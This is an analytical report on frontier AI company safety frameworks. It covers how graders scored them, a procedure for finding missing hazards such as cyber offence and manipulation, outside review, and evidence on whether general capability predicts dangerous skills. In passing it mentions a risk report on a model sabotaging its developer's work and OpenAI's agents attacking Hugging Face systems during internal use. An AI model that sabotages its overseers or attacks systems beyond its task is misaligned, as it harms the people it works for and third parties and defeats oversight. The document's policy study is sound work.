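SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The Future of Life Institute rated DeepMind well above Meta overall in both editions. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard run by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

These differences arise mostly because the graders counted different things. SaferAI considered only what companies promise in their frameworks, and Meta's framework describes in some detail how a model might lead to a catastrophe. SaferAI calls this risk modelling and awards up to 10 points for it. Meta earned 4.1 and DeepMind 1.3, a 2.8-point gap that is larger than Meta's overall lead. DeepMind also lost marks for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other two graders gave credit for safety research and published test results, and DeepMind has much more of both than Meta.

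SaferAI's own ranking of DeepMind and Meta has changed for a similar reason. In October 2024 it gave DeepMind twice Meta's score, according to Semafor, but by the next round Meta had overtaken DeepMind. Between the two rounds, Meta published its framework, and SaferAI stopped counting research papers and the documents that companies publish with individual models. Part of Meta's gain may therefore have come from the change in method.

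The Future of Life Institute also graded companies that have no framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D−, partly because they have dedicated safety teams. Crediting those teams makes sense when grading a company's general approach to safety, but an audit of framework coverage should give both companies zero for every hazard.

### A procedure for finding gaps

Earlier rubrics were not designed to find missing hazards either. SaferAI describes one by Alaga and colleagues, with seven criteria graded from A to F, and another with nine broad criteria, such as clarity and robustness. Neither included grades for actual companies. The procedure below follows SaferAI in paying attention to wording, but it keeps the hazards separate.

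1. **Choose a reference list before reading the framework.** An auditor who starts from the company's own list will never find anything missing. The EU's four specified risks are a reasonable starting point, with automated AI research added because so many companies track it. California's list would be a poor choice for cyber offence, because it covers only unsupervised attacks.

2. **Decide which documents count, and note their versions.** Companies now publish voluntary frameworks, compliance frameworks written for regulators, and reports on particular models. An auditor can use all three but should score them separately, because a company can abandon a practice more easily than a promise, and a voluntary promise more easily than a legal one.

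3. **Score the five elements for each hazard.** Give 0 if the name, threshold, test, safeguard or decision rule is missing. Give 1 if it is vague or optional, and 2 if two outsiders with the same evidence would probably agree on whether the company had complied. The maximum for each hazard is 10. Don't average across hazards. A company with 10 for CBRN and 0 for cyber offence would average 5, the same as a company with a mediocre policy on both, and the average would hide the gap.

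4. **Look for the reason behind each omission.** A good reason identifies the test that the hazard fails, gives some evidence, and describes what would make the company reconsider. "We handle this under another policy" is acceptable only if the other policy contains the missing elements.

5. **Look for a process that could find unlisted hazards.** SaferAI's criteria are useful here. It wanted companies to let experts explore a model freely before release, to explain how much time and access those experts would get, and to reassess the known hazards in light of what they found.

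6. **Compare the text with what the company did.** Check whether the company ran the tests, applied the safeguards and followed the decision rule for its latest model. Also check whether it changed the rule shortly before it would have applied.

The last step can change the verdict. xAI promised in its framework to share its test results, then released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them. A draft of the framework had set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded them on cyber tests. The final version, published the month after the model's release, contained no such thresholds.

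Anthropic relaxed its security standard a week before releasing a model that had to meet it, dropping the requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders. SaferAI marked Anthropic down for this and wrote that the company had given no justification. Anthropic did give one in its changelog, arguing that the main danger at that level was large numbers of people getting around the model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal the model added little to that danger. The reason is plausible, but the timing is still worth noting in an audit.

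### Cyber offence and manipulation at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are good test cases because each company leaves something out of its voluntary framework that it covers elsewhere.

**OpenAI scores 7 out of 10 on cyber offence.** It names the hazard, which earns 2. Its thresholds earn 1 because they describe real abilities, but people could reasonably disagree about what counts as removing a "bottleneck" or how many protected systems are "many". A more generous auditor would give the Critical threshold 2. Testing earns 1 because OpenAI explains well how it gets the best performance out of a model but doesn't commit to a schedule. Safeguards also earn 1 because OpenAI sets out detailed security requirements for a High model, but offers its protections against misuse only as "potential safeguards" and hasn't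 defined the standard for a Critical model.

The decision rule scores 2 because the roles are clear and the board can reverse leadership's decision. The Future of Life Institute's panel objected that leadership can overrule the advisers. That criticism is fair, but the rule exists and an outsider could check whether OpenAI had followed it. This kind of audit can show whether a commitment is present and clear, but not whether a threshold is low enough or a safeguard is strong enough. SaferAI acknowledges the same limit in its own scores.

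OpenAI scores 0 on harmful manipulation. Persuasion is on neither of its lists. OpenAI says it handles the risk under other policies, but this is only a partial reason because it hasn't said which of its five published tests persuasion fails.

Anthropic scores 0 on cyber offence because none of its policy's four thresholds covers it, and the policy doesn't explain the omission. Some people have authority to approve or delay a model, but the policy doesn't require them to consider cyber offence when they decide. The recommendation about all catastrophic misuse is a general commitment, so it belongs under the fifth step.

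Anthropic scores 0 on harmful manipulation. A quick search of its policy could mislead an auditor, because the policy recommends that developers provide evidence that their models are not inclined to "deceive, manipulate, or sabotage users". That recommendation covers models that mislead people on their own initiative, and would not address a government that openly instructs an obedient model to deceive voters.

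Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has much of a process for hazards that its framework doesn't list. Anthropic can add new hazards to its Risk Reports but isn't required to search for them. OpenAI has research categories, but SaferAI found no commitment to search for new hazards before release.

### When more documents count

The scores change considerably when an auditor includes other documents. The second column of scores below includes the compliance frameworks, and the third also includes what each company has reported doing with particular models.

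| Company and hazard | Voluntary framework | With compliance framework | With reported practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber offence | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| OpenAI, harmful manipulation | 0 | At least 3 | At least 3 |
| Anthropic, cyber offence | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Anthropic, harmful manipulation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI gains at least 3 points on manipulation because its Frontier Governance Framework names the hazard and sets risk tiers for it. This minimum includes only those two elements, with the tiers counted as 1 point.

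Anthropic scores 5 for cyber offence. Its own announcement of its compliance framework supports 2 points for naming the hazard and 1 each for the threshold, test and safeguard. An auditor might reasonably add a sixth point for the decision rule, because California's law also requires a framework to cover reviews before release.

Anthropic's announcement doesn't list manipulation. As a signatory of the EU's Code, Anthropic must assess it anyway and explain its limits to the AI Office, but outside auditors can't use a commitment that only a regulator can read.

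In the last column, both companies get full marks for tests and safeguards on cyber offence. OpenAI's system cards describe its cyber tests, classifiers and scheme for verified defenders. Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills, and it kept Mythos 5 from general release because of that model's skills.

On cyber offence, the gap between the two companies shrinks from 7 points to 2 as the audit considers more evidence. The remaining gap is entirely in the decision rule. Anthropic has often done what a cyber threshold would have required, but it hasn't publicly promised to do so again. Whether an auditor considers the two companies far apart or nearly equal depends mostly on how much weight they give to such a promise.

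SaferAI had good reasons to leave practice out. A system card records what a company did with one model, and the company may do something different with the next. Including practice also favours large companies, which publish more. But an audit that ignores practice can underrate a careful company that writes little down and overrate a careless one that writes well. Reporting written commitments and practice in separate columns avoids having to choose, and it shows readers which protections a company could drop without breaking a commitment.

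Reported practice can also score 2 and still have weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute found that no company had run human uplift trials on the flagship models it examined. OpenAI told the institute that its external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". This delay is serious for cyber offence because a model with strong hacking skills could attack other systems while only employees were using it, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face.

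### Who checks compliance

An outside auditor with access to a company could answer many of these questions, but few companies commit to giving one a large role. SaferAI gave G42 the highest score for external audits, 90%, because G42 commits to a yearly check on whether it has followed its framework. Anthropic scored 75%, OpenAI 50%, and Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI 10% each. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

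Anthropic still commissions an outside review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could check that Anthropic published its Risk Reports on time, shared the unredacted versions with at least 200 employees and explained how it chose which risks to assess. These checks are useful because companies do miss deadlines and skip steps, but Anthropic could pass them all without assessing cyber offence, because its policy doesn't require it to.

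The 2026 rewrite added a second, more demanding kind of review. An outside organisation reads a Risk Report with almost nothing removed, then publishes its opinion of the evidence and reasoning. The reviewer can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and Anthropic can't restrict what the reviewer publishes except to protect confidential information. SaferAI would probably have scored this above the zero it gave version 2.2 for non-interference. A reviewer could also challenge the choice of hazards, since each Risk Report must include the criteria for that choice.

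Anthropic has to arrange this review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company from outside its board, asks for it, or if a Risk Report has significant redactions and covers a model past the automated research threshold. If a model were exceptionally good at hacking but below that threshold, no outsider would have to examine Anthropic's judgement about it unless the trust asked.

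## The arguments for general commitments and for named ones

General commitments work best against dangers that nobody has listed yet, and named commitments work best against known ones. A company can make both, so the two approaches conflict only over hazards that are both known and severe, such as cyber offence. For those hazards, the case for a named commitment is stronger. Most arguments for relying on a general one actually support flexible tests or a short list of hazards, and a company can have either and still set a cyber threshold.

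### Hazards that nobody has foreseen

People can list only the hazards they have thought of. Models keep gaining abilities, some of which create unexpected dangers, so any list will eventually leave out something serious. Anthropic makes this point from experience. When it wrote its first policy in 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces. By early 2026 they could browse the web, run code and work through long tasks by themselves, and each new ability had brought new risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns that a tidy taxonomy of risks can also mislead people, because it looks complete even when it isn't.

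Codebreaking is a good test of this argument. Most cyber thresholds concern models that find flaws in software or break into networks. A model might instead discover a mathematical shortcut for breaking a widely used encryption method, which wouldn't require attacking any particular computer. Switching to a better method wouldn't protect messages that an eavesdropper had already recorded. A company could test carefully for software exploits and network attacks and still miss this hazard. A general commitment to prevent severe harm of any kind would cover it, at least in principle.

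In practice, Anthropic dealt with codebreaking by naming it. In *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, the company announced that it was extending its cyber safeguards and customer rules to cover new or improved ways of breaking widely used cryptography. Someone had to notice the danger before Anthropic could name it, and it helped that the company already had cyber safeguards to extend.

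Lists of hazards are incomplete, which supports a duty to keep searching for hazards and adding them, but is no reason to remove a known one. A company with a general commitment won't find unforeseen hazards either, unless it pays people to look for them.

### Rules that go out of date

Anthropic's early rules were very specific, and some caused trouble within a year. The company had promised to test its models every three months, but found that its teams were focusing on running tests often at the expense of improving them. It breached its policy by finishing one round three days late because staff were improving their methods. It also replaced some placeholder tasks with stronger ones, though a strict reader could argue that it should have amended the policy first. By 2026 Anthropic had concluded that a fixed list of controls for future models was "overly rigid".

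Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite and had earlier written the Carnegie Endowment's primer on if-then commitments, makes the fullest case for looser rules. He argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that a rigid commitment makes the wrong decision harder if its writers predicted the future correctly, but makes the right one harder if they predicted badly.

Karnofsky gives security as an example. The old policy led Anthropic to put a lot of work into a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which make it harder to steal a model's weights. He thinks this was a reasonable bet but worries that it took effort away from many duller improvements that would have helped against more kinds of attack. He also expects people who find a rule unreasonable to satisfy its wording and neglect its purpose.

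These are good objections to fixing tests, schedules and controls in advance, but much weaker objections to naming a hazard. In 2024 Anthropic kept its capability thresholds but stopped specifying the tests, and required staff to make a positive case that a model was still far enough from each threshold. A company could treat a cyber threshold the same way, by stating publicly which ability worries it and letting its experts replace the tests as models improve. OpenAI more or less did this when it retired cyber tests that had become too easy but kept the two levels they were meant to detect.

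General triggers need revising too. Anthropic worded its automated research threshold three ways in less than five months. The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. In April the company clarified that it meant progress in what AI can do, because some readers thought it meant doubling researchers' productivity, which might speed up progress by much less. In July it had to explain how the threshold would apply if progress was steady or slowing. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The revisions were probably needed because overall AI progress is harder to define than a single dangerous skill.

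### How many hazards a company can take seriously

Safety teams have limited time, so a company that tries to cover every hazard may not cover any of them well. The Frontier Model Forum points out that AI developers have to consider a far wider range of risks than a nuclear plant operator does, because people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything. Karnofsky wants policies to reduce risk as much as possible for each unit of "business pain". He argues that a policy that demands a lot of work for a small gain in safety distracts the people who care most about safety and makes others resent the whole idea.

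These points are sensible, but a company that names only a few hazards still has to decide which ones. GovAI suggests that Anthropic may have removed cyber operations and radiological and nuclear weapons from its list because it now thinks they are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic hasn't confirmed this.

Whether it would be a good reason depends on what counts as a catastrophe. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the British government's national risk register applies the word to events that kill more than 1,000 people or cause tens of billions of pounds in damage. An attack that shut down hospitals and payment systems across a country could plausibly reach that level. It seems much less likely to threaten human survival, which is closer to what Anthropic means by a catastrophe. A company can reasonably choose the higher standard, but it should tell readers if that is why it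 leaves out a hazard.

Leaving out cyber offence also does not save Anthropic much work, because the company already tests its models' hacking skills, runs cyber safeguards and restricts access to its strongest models. Not setting a threshold mainly lets it avoid deciding in advance which results would change its plans. That decision is difficult, but Anthropic has to make it each time it releases a stronger model.

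### Limits on risk and limits on ability

A general commitment can be a **risk threshold**, which specifies how much risk is too much. For example, a company might promise that its model will not raise the yearly chance of a $10 billion cyberattack by more than one percentage point. A capability threshold does not specify an amount of risk.

Older industries routinely use risk thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant each year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

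Risk thresholds have an advantage because risk is what people care about. Ziosi and colleagues describe capability thresholds as a proxy for risk that often misses the circumstances in which a model is used. The same hacking skill is more dangerous when many criminals want to use it and hospitals are slow to update their software. A company that looks only at the model's test scores will struggle to explain why it chose one level of protection rather than another.

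The disadvantage is that nobody can measure the risk accurately enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five criminal groups could attempt a $10 billion attack in a given year, and each has an independent 0.4% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.004)⁵ ≈ 2.0%.

If a new model makes two more groups capable of trying, the chance rises to about 2.8% and the company has kept its promise, but with three more groups it rises to about 3.2% and the company has broken it. Releasing the model would depend on whether it was going to help two groups or three. AI developers mostly have to ask experts for such estimates, while nuclear engineers can base theirs on long records of component failures.

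A limit on harm also covers only the routes to that harm that someone has described. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that a threshold based on outcomes specifies both the outcomes that the company won't tolerate and the scenarios in which someone could use a model to produce them. Developers then test whether the model makes those scenarios possible.

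The most basic argument for naming hazards is that a tester can't test how dangerous a model is in general. The tester has to choose a task, such as breaking into a copy of a company's network, and that requires having a particular danger in mind. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) accordingly defines capability thresholds by the specific abilities that matter in a threat scenario. A company that makes only a general promise still has to choose which hazards to test for, but it does so privately, so outsiders can't tell which ones it left out.

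The two kinds of threshold are probably most useful together. A company can start from the harm it refuses to accept, work out which abilities would make that harm likely, and use those abilities as thresholds for everyday decisions. An overall limit on risk is still worth having because a company that considers only one hazard at a time would miss the total. For example, a model that adds 0.8 percentage points of risk in each of five hazard domains stays within a one-point limit for each but adds nearly four points overall.

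### Automated research as an advance warning

Anthropic expects automated AI research to bring on all the other threats quickly, which is another reason to rely on a threshold for such research. A company that strengthens its safeguards at that threshold should be better prepared for dangers that have not appeared yet, including ones it couldn't have named.

This works only for dangers that appear after the trigger, and cyber offence appeared before it. By August 2026 Anthropic had already kept two models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Mythos 5, from general release because of their hacking skills. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026), the company did not determine that it had met the automated research threshold until November, and it based this on what it expected from future models. A company that waited for the general trigger before preparing for cyberattacks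 would have been months late.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed an early warning threshold, which could support the objection that Anthropic should have recognised the trigger sooner. But Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview before then. How often this happens with other hazards depends on how closely dangerous skills follow general ability, but one clear case shows that the general trigger can't be the only protection.

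Anthropic seems to see the problem, and notes in its policy that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards. A cyber threshold would fit that description well. The automated research threshold would then be most useful for hazards that arrive late, such as a weapon from a scientific field that nobody tests for yet.

### Safeguards and the people who run them

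Protections against misuse don't necessarily prevent loss of control. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that loss of control depends partly on how carefully developers train a model and how well they can inspect its workings. Even cyberattacks and biological weapons, both kinds of misuse, need different safeguards. A classifier that blocks advice on biological weapons isn't designed to block a question about how to get from one hacked computer to the next.

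Supporters of general commitments can fairly reply that much of what protects against one hazard also protects against others. In 2024 Anthropic planned four layers of misuse safeguards, mainly with CBRN weapons in mind: limits on access, classifiers that check conversations as they happen, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response when someone finds a way around the other three. All four would be useful against cyberattacks, and a company that has built them for biology has a considerable head start. But it still has to decide which cyber requests to block and how much to inconvenience legitimate security researchers. Even a company with working cyber safeguards may have to extend them, as Anthropic did for codebreaking.

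Karnofsky provides the best evidence that a named commitment also helps get the safety work done. He believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse for chemical and biological weapons without something very like its scaling policy. His view carries particular weight because he generally argues against rigid commitments.

Researchers gave priority to the classifiers largely because of the policy. Engineers had to fit them into Anthropic's products and keep their operating costs low. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, and decided who should get an exemption. Companies that offer Claude on their own platforms had to apply the same rules. Many of the people involved were busy with other things or had their own opinions about what was dangerous. The policy gave them a common goal, and the executive responsible for it met regularly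 with the departments.

Anthropic has since blocked multiple accounts whose use of its models could have supported the development of biological weapons, as McPhillips reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (2026).

Karnofsky's account comes from one person at one company, and he isn't sure the result was worth all the effort. A hazard can also get attention without being named in a framework. Anthropic has researchers who track how people use AI in cyberattacks, and it has restricted models even though its framework has no cyber threshold. Those researchers may still find it harder to get help from a busy product team shortly before a release, because they can't point to a public commitment.

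A named goal also has to be close enough for people to work towards. According to Karnofsky, staff worked on the first set of stricter safeguards with urgency and focus, although they disagreed about how strong the security was supposed to be. The next set required protection against state-backed attackers, which he thought Anthropic could achieve in time only by pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something with a similar effect. The goal seemed "daunting and abstract", and staff could either gamble on unlikely solutions or make small improvements and hope they wouldn't need the rest soon. For cyber offence, this suggests that a company should set its first threshold at a level its models are about to reach, with safeguards it already knows how to build.

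### Whether a duty to argue can bind a company

Anthropic's policy now relies less on lists of required safeguards and more on "a strong argument" that risk is low. Once a model passes the automated research threshold, the recommended argument must cover every user, including those backed by a powerful state.

Taken literally, this commitment is very demanding. An argument about all catastrophic misuse fails if it omits one plausible route, so discussing only biology would not be enough. A general commitment like this could force a company to deal with cyber offence without naming it, but only if someone had the authority to reject the argument as incomplete.

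At Anthropic, most of that authority stays inside the company. Anthropic chooses which risks to assess beyond those its four thresholds cover. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a report only if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by comparing its risks with those from other developers. GovAI concludes that Anthropic will effectively be evaluating its own work until stronger outside review exists.

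A company could publish a hundred careful, accurate pages showing that its model can't help anyone make a pathogen and won't sabotage its developer, even though the model can also shut down a national payment system. If the company had promised only to argue about the risks it selected, it would have kept its promise. But if it had promised to test for cyber offence and report the results, anyone could see that it had broken that promise by leaving them out.

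So a duty to argue can bind a company on the questions it has to answer, but it does little about questions the company is free to leave out. Anthropic recognises part of this problem, conceding that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. It would prefer third parties to decide which developers must make these arguments and whether the arguments are good enough, which could make a general duty very strong.

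One clear advantage of arguments is that they can continue when tests stop giving clear answers. In February 2026 Anthropic, still using an older threshold for AI research, determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed it, but admitted that this required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It supplemented that judgement with a published report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. The report gave outsiders more to examine than a bare statement that the model was below the threshold. But Anthropic was arguing about a risk that its policy already named.

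METR's review of the August Risk Report shows how a written threshold helps outsiders. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but disagreed about whether they might have crossed the early warning threshold. It could make such a specific objection because it had a threshold to compare the models with, and because Anthropic had shared a private version of the report and other unpublished data. Anthropic has no published cyber threshold, so a reviewer worried about hacking could object that the report had no chapter on it, but couldn't say that a model had crossed the threshold.

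### Promises that a company can withdraw

Companies can break named commitments too. Anthropic opened its May 2025 policy by describing it as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards, but dropped that language nine months later. GovAI points out that a footnote in the old policy also contained an escape clause. The original clause applied only in an extreme emergency, but from the second version onwards it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same threshold without equivalent ones. Many people still understood the promise as binding, and Anthropic hadn't corrected them. In a comment under Karnofsky's post, one reader recalled Anthropic employees saying explicitly that outsiders should hold the company to the policy. Anthropic has lost some trust because of the change, and this loss is the main subject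 of Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

GovAI still prefers the new policy on balance. In its view, the alternatives were for Anthropic to pause and fall behind competitors, or to use the escape clause while insisting that it was adding very little risk. But GovAI believes Anthropic could have made more commitments that didn't depend on its competitors, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval for models above a certain level of ability.

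GovAI and Karnofsky also worry that if crossing a threshold means a long and costly pause, a company has a strong reason to conclude that its model hasn't crossed it. This is a serious problem, but a company would be just as reluctant to admit crossing a general threshold as one for a named hazard if the consequences were the same. The best remedy is to make the first response affordable, for instance by restricting who can use a model's hacking skills while keeping the rest of the product available to everyone.

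A named commitment reliably provides a public record. GovAI could report that cyber operations had disappeared from Anthropic's policy only because an earlier version had mentioned them. The benefit is modest, since Anthropic still removed the hazard from its policy, but the record gave other people a chance to object.

### A short list with a duty to search

A company could combine the two approaches fairly easily. It would set thresholds for the few hazards already known to be severe, search regularly for others, publish a reason for each serious candidate it leaves out, and keep a general trigger as a backstop. The EU's code comes closest to this, whereas none of the companies in SaferAI's audit had committed to such a search before release.

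Ziosi and colleagues describe a tool that would suit the second part, a **risk register**, which other industries use to record the risks they have identified. A good register also records the assumptions behind each search, the methods used and any later changes. An entry for codebreaking, with invented details, might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| How staff found it | A mathematician testing the model saw it make progress on a problem related to a common encryption method |
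| Route to harm | An attacker reads recorded messages or forges digital signatures |
| Decision | No separate threshold for now |
| Reason | The model does no better than published methods |
| Reconsider if | A model beats the best published attack on a simplified version of the method |
| Not examined | Encryption methods used only by governments |

The fifth line is the most important because it turns the omission of a hazard into an if-then commitment. If Anthropic had filled in such an entry when it removed cyber operations, outsiders could have checked whether later models met the condition for restoring that category.

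This design would take more work than a short list alone. If a full assessment takes a specialist team six weeks, covering five hazards takes 120 team-weeks a year on a three-month schedule and 60 on a six-month one. These figures are invented, but Anthropic's experience with its three-month schedule shows that frequent assessment can be a real burden and can make the tests worse. A company could reduce the work by running quick tests on every new model and saving the full assessment for hazards where the quick tests no longer rule out danger. A hazard on the register but not on the list might need only an occasional check of whether its condition for reconsideration has been met. The company would also need a way to discard weak candidates, or its staff could spend too much of their time explaining why unlikely hazards don't need attention. The Frontier Model Forum's four features, such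 as severity and a credible path to harm, would work reasonably well as a filter.

The other drawback is that readers might trust a framework with five thresholds and a long register more than they should, because it would look more complete than the current ones. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that frontier frameworks fall short of even the basic risk management standards of mature industries, although many of these frameworks address global catastrophes.

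The search would certainly miss some risks. Ziosi and colleagues find that existing methods are poor at identifying unknown risks and complicated interactions. One method starts from a possible disaster and works backwards to its causes. It can be useful when there is little evidence, but it works badly for dynamics such as competition between companies. Databases of past AI incidents mainly contain those that attracted public attention, which may not be the most likely or the worst harms. A company could also repeat the same brainstorming session with the same people every year and keep finding nothing.

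An unsuccessful search is therefore only weak evidence that there was nothing to find. The company can strengthen that evidence somewhat by bringing in outside experts from fields its own staff don't know well, and by publishing where they looked, how long they had and what they didn't examine.

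## Whether general capability predicts hazardous capability

Models that do well on general tests usually do well on tests of dangerous skills too. But the link is too loose to rule out that a particular new model has gained a dangerous skill early, and a company that relies on a single general threshold needs to rule that out. The best evidence for the link also comes from tests of subjects such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge, rather than tests of dangerous skills.

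### Measuring overall ability

The simplest measure of whether one capability predicts another is the correlation between models' scores on two benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. A correlation of 1 means that scores on one benchmark perfectly predict scores on the other, and 0 means that they don't help predict them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared model rankings on about 15 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model that is good at mathematics is therefore usually good at coding too, though there are many exceptions.

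Researchers can then test whether a single common factor explains most of this agreement. Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. Factor analysis is similar but allows for errors specific to each benchmark, such as those caused by an unusual answer format, which principal component analysis mixes in with real ability (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2026). Both methods estimate the share of variance that the common factor explains. The square root of that share is roughly the correlation between a typical benchmark and the factor, so a share of 75% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.87.

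A composite index gives each model a single number. Epoch AI's index uses a formula from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*:

score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores rise with ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit better scores 73%. Because each benchmark has its own difficulty, the index can compare models that never took the same test.

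Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained an average of 81% of the variation. This is a good result for such a simple formula, but they acknowledge that no single number can fully describe what a model can do. The index Epoch AI now publishes uses 41 benchmarks.

### How strong the common factor is

Researchers consistently find a strong common factor, but their estimates of how much it explains differ. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a very high figure from a small sample and cites a larger study by Ilić and Gignac (2024). Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports the lowest figure, and the factor analysis in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) falls in between.

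| Source | Models | Benchmarks | Variance explained by the main factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | About half |

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses the largest dataset, covering more than 4,000 openly available models on six benchmarks. It found that a general factor combined with a separate factor for each benchmark predicted results better than a general factor alone. In some cases, as models grew, their scores improved on one benchmark but fell on another.

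The choice of benchmarks seems to matter little for a model's overall position. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 between Epoch AI's index and another built from different benchmarks, across 118 model versions. This is reassuring for anyone defining a general threshold, but it doesn't establish that skill in hacking or biology rises with general capability. None of these studies reports how closely a dangerous skill follows the common factor. Epoch AI's benchmark categories, for example, are mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other".

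The reason for the common factor also matters for hazards. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. Models might have one underlying ability, so that improving it makes them better at everything. Or they might have many unrelated abilities that rise together because customers want, and developers work on, all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. In the first case, though, a dangerous skill would rise even if nobody trained for it. In the second, it would rise only if developers trained for something close to it, and a developer that concentrated on a related skill could get far ahead of the trend.

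Epoch AI found weak evidence for the second possibility. After it removed the general factor, the largest remaining pattern mainly separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. The Claude models did better than expected at long computer tasks and worse than expected at vision and mathematics. The pattern was only borderline significant, but it fits Anthropic's emphasis on coding, which is the ordinary skill closest to hacking.

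### How often a general threshold would miss

Even a high correlation leaves a lot of room for error. Suppose, for illustration, that general ability and cyber ability are jointly normal with correlation ρ. Both are measured in standard deviations above the average, and each has a threshold of 2. A new model scores 1.5 on general ability, which is below the threshold. Its cyber ability has an expected value of 1.5ρ and a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²).

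With ρ = 0.9, the expected value is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 and the standard deviation is √(1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.436. The cyber threshold is therefore

(2 − 1.35) / 0.436 ≈ 1.49

standard deviations above what the company should expect. A normal variable exceeds that level about 7% of the time.

| | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cyber ability | 1.35 | 1.47 |
| Standard deviation | 0.436 | 0.199 |
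| Distance to the cyber threshold, in standard deviations | 1.49 | 2.66 |
| Chance that the model has already passed it | 7% | 0.4% |
| Share of all models past the cyber threshold that are still below the general one | 41% | 19% |

In this example, a small change in the correlation makes the model about 17 times less likely to already be dangerous. But a correlation of 0.98 would mean that general ability explained 96% of the variation in cyber ability, more than the main factor explains in any of the studies above. Benchmarks are noisy, so the underlying abilities may be more closely related than the scores suggest, but a company would need evidence of that before relying on it.

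The last row is more worrying because, at a correlation of 0.9, about four in ten models with dangerous cyber skills would not yet have triggered the general threshold. Even at 0.98, about one in five would not have.

A company could miss fewer of these models by lowering the general threshold. If it moved the threshold from 2 to 1 and the correlation was 0.9, it would miss only about 1% of the models with dangerous cyber skills. But about 16% of all models would then trigger the general threshold, up from 2%, and most of them would lack dangerous cyber skills. A low general threshold could be a sensible trigger for more testing. Using it to trigger strict safeguards would be expensive, because most of the models would not need them, and a cyber test would soon identify those that did.

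Published correlations between models' skills can overstate how closely those skills are related among the newest models. A model from 2019 does worse than a model from 2026 at nearly everything, so a sample that includes both will show high correlations between almost any two skills. Epoch AI warns about this effect. Krakauer found that the main factor explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, though the second sample is too small to prove that the factor is weakening.

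The effect can be large. Suppose that recent models vary only a third as much in general ability as the full sample, but are just as scattered around the trend. A correlation of 0.9 in the full sample then falls to

0.3 / √(0.3² + 0.19) ≈ 0.57

among the recent models. General ability would still separate new models from old ones, but it would be a poor guide to which of the latest models was the best hacker.

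### Trends in biology, cyber offence and self-replication

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures dangerous skills directly. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released from 2022 to October 2025:

| Skill | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Answering open-ended biology questions | 40% below the expert score in 2022 | 60% above it in 2025 |
| Solving problems in laboratory experiments | First model to beat experts in mid-2024 | Almost 90% above the expert score in 2025 |
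| Cyber tasks for someone with under a year's experience | Below 9% success in late 2023 | 50% in 2025 |
| Cyber tasks that usually need ten years' experience | No successes before 2025 | First successes in 2025 |
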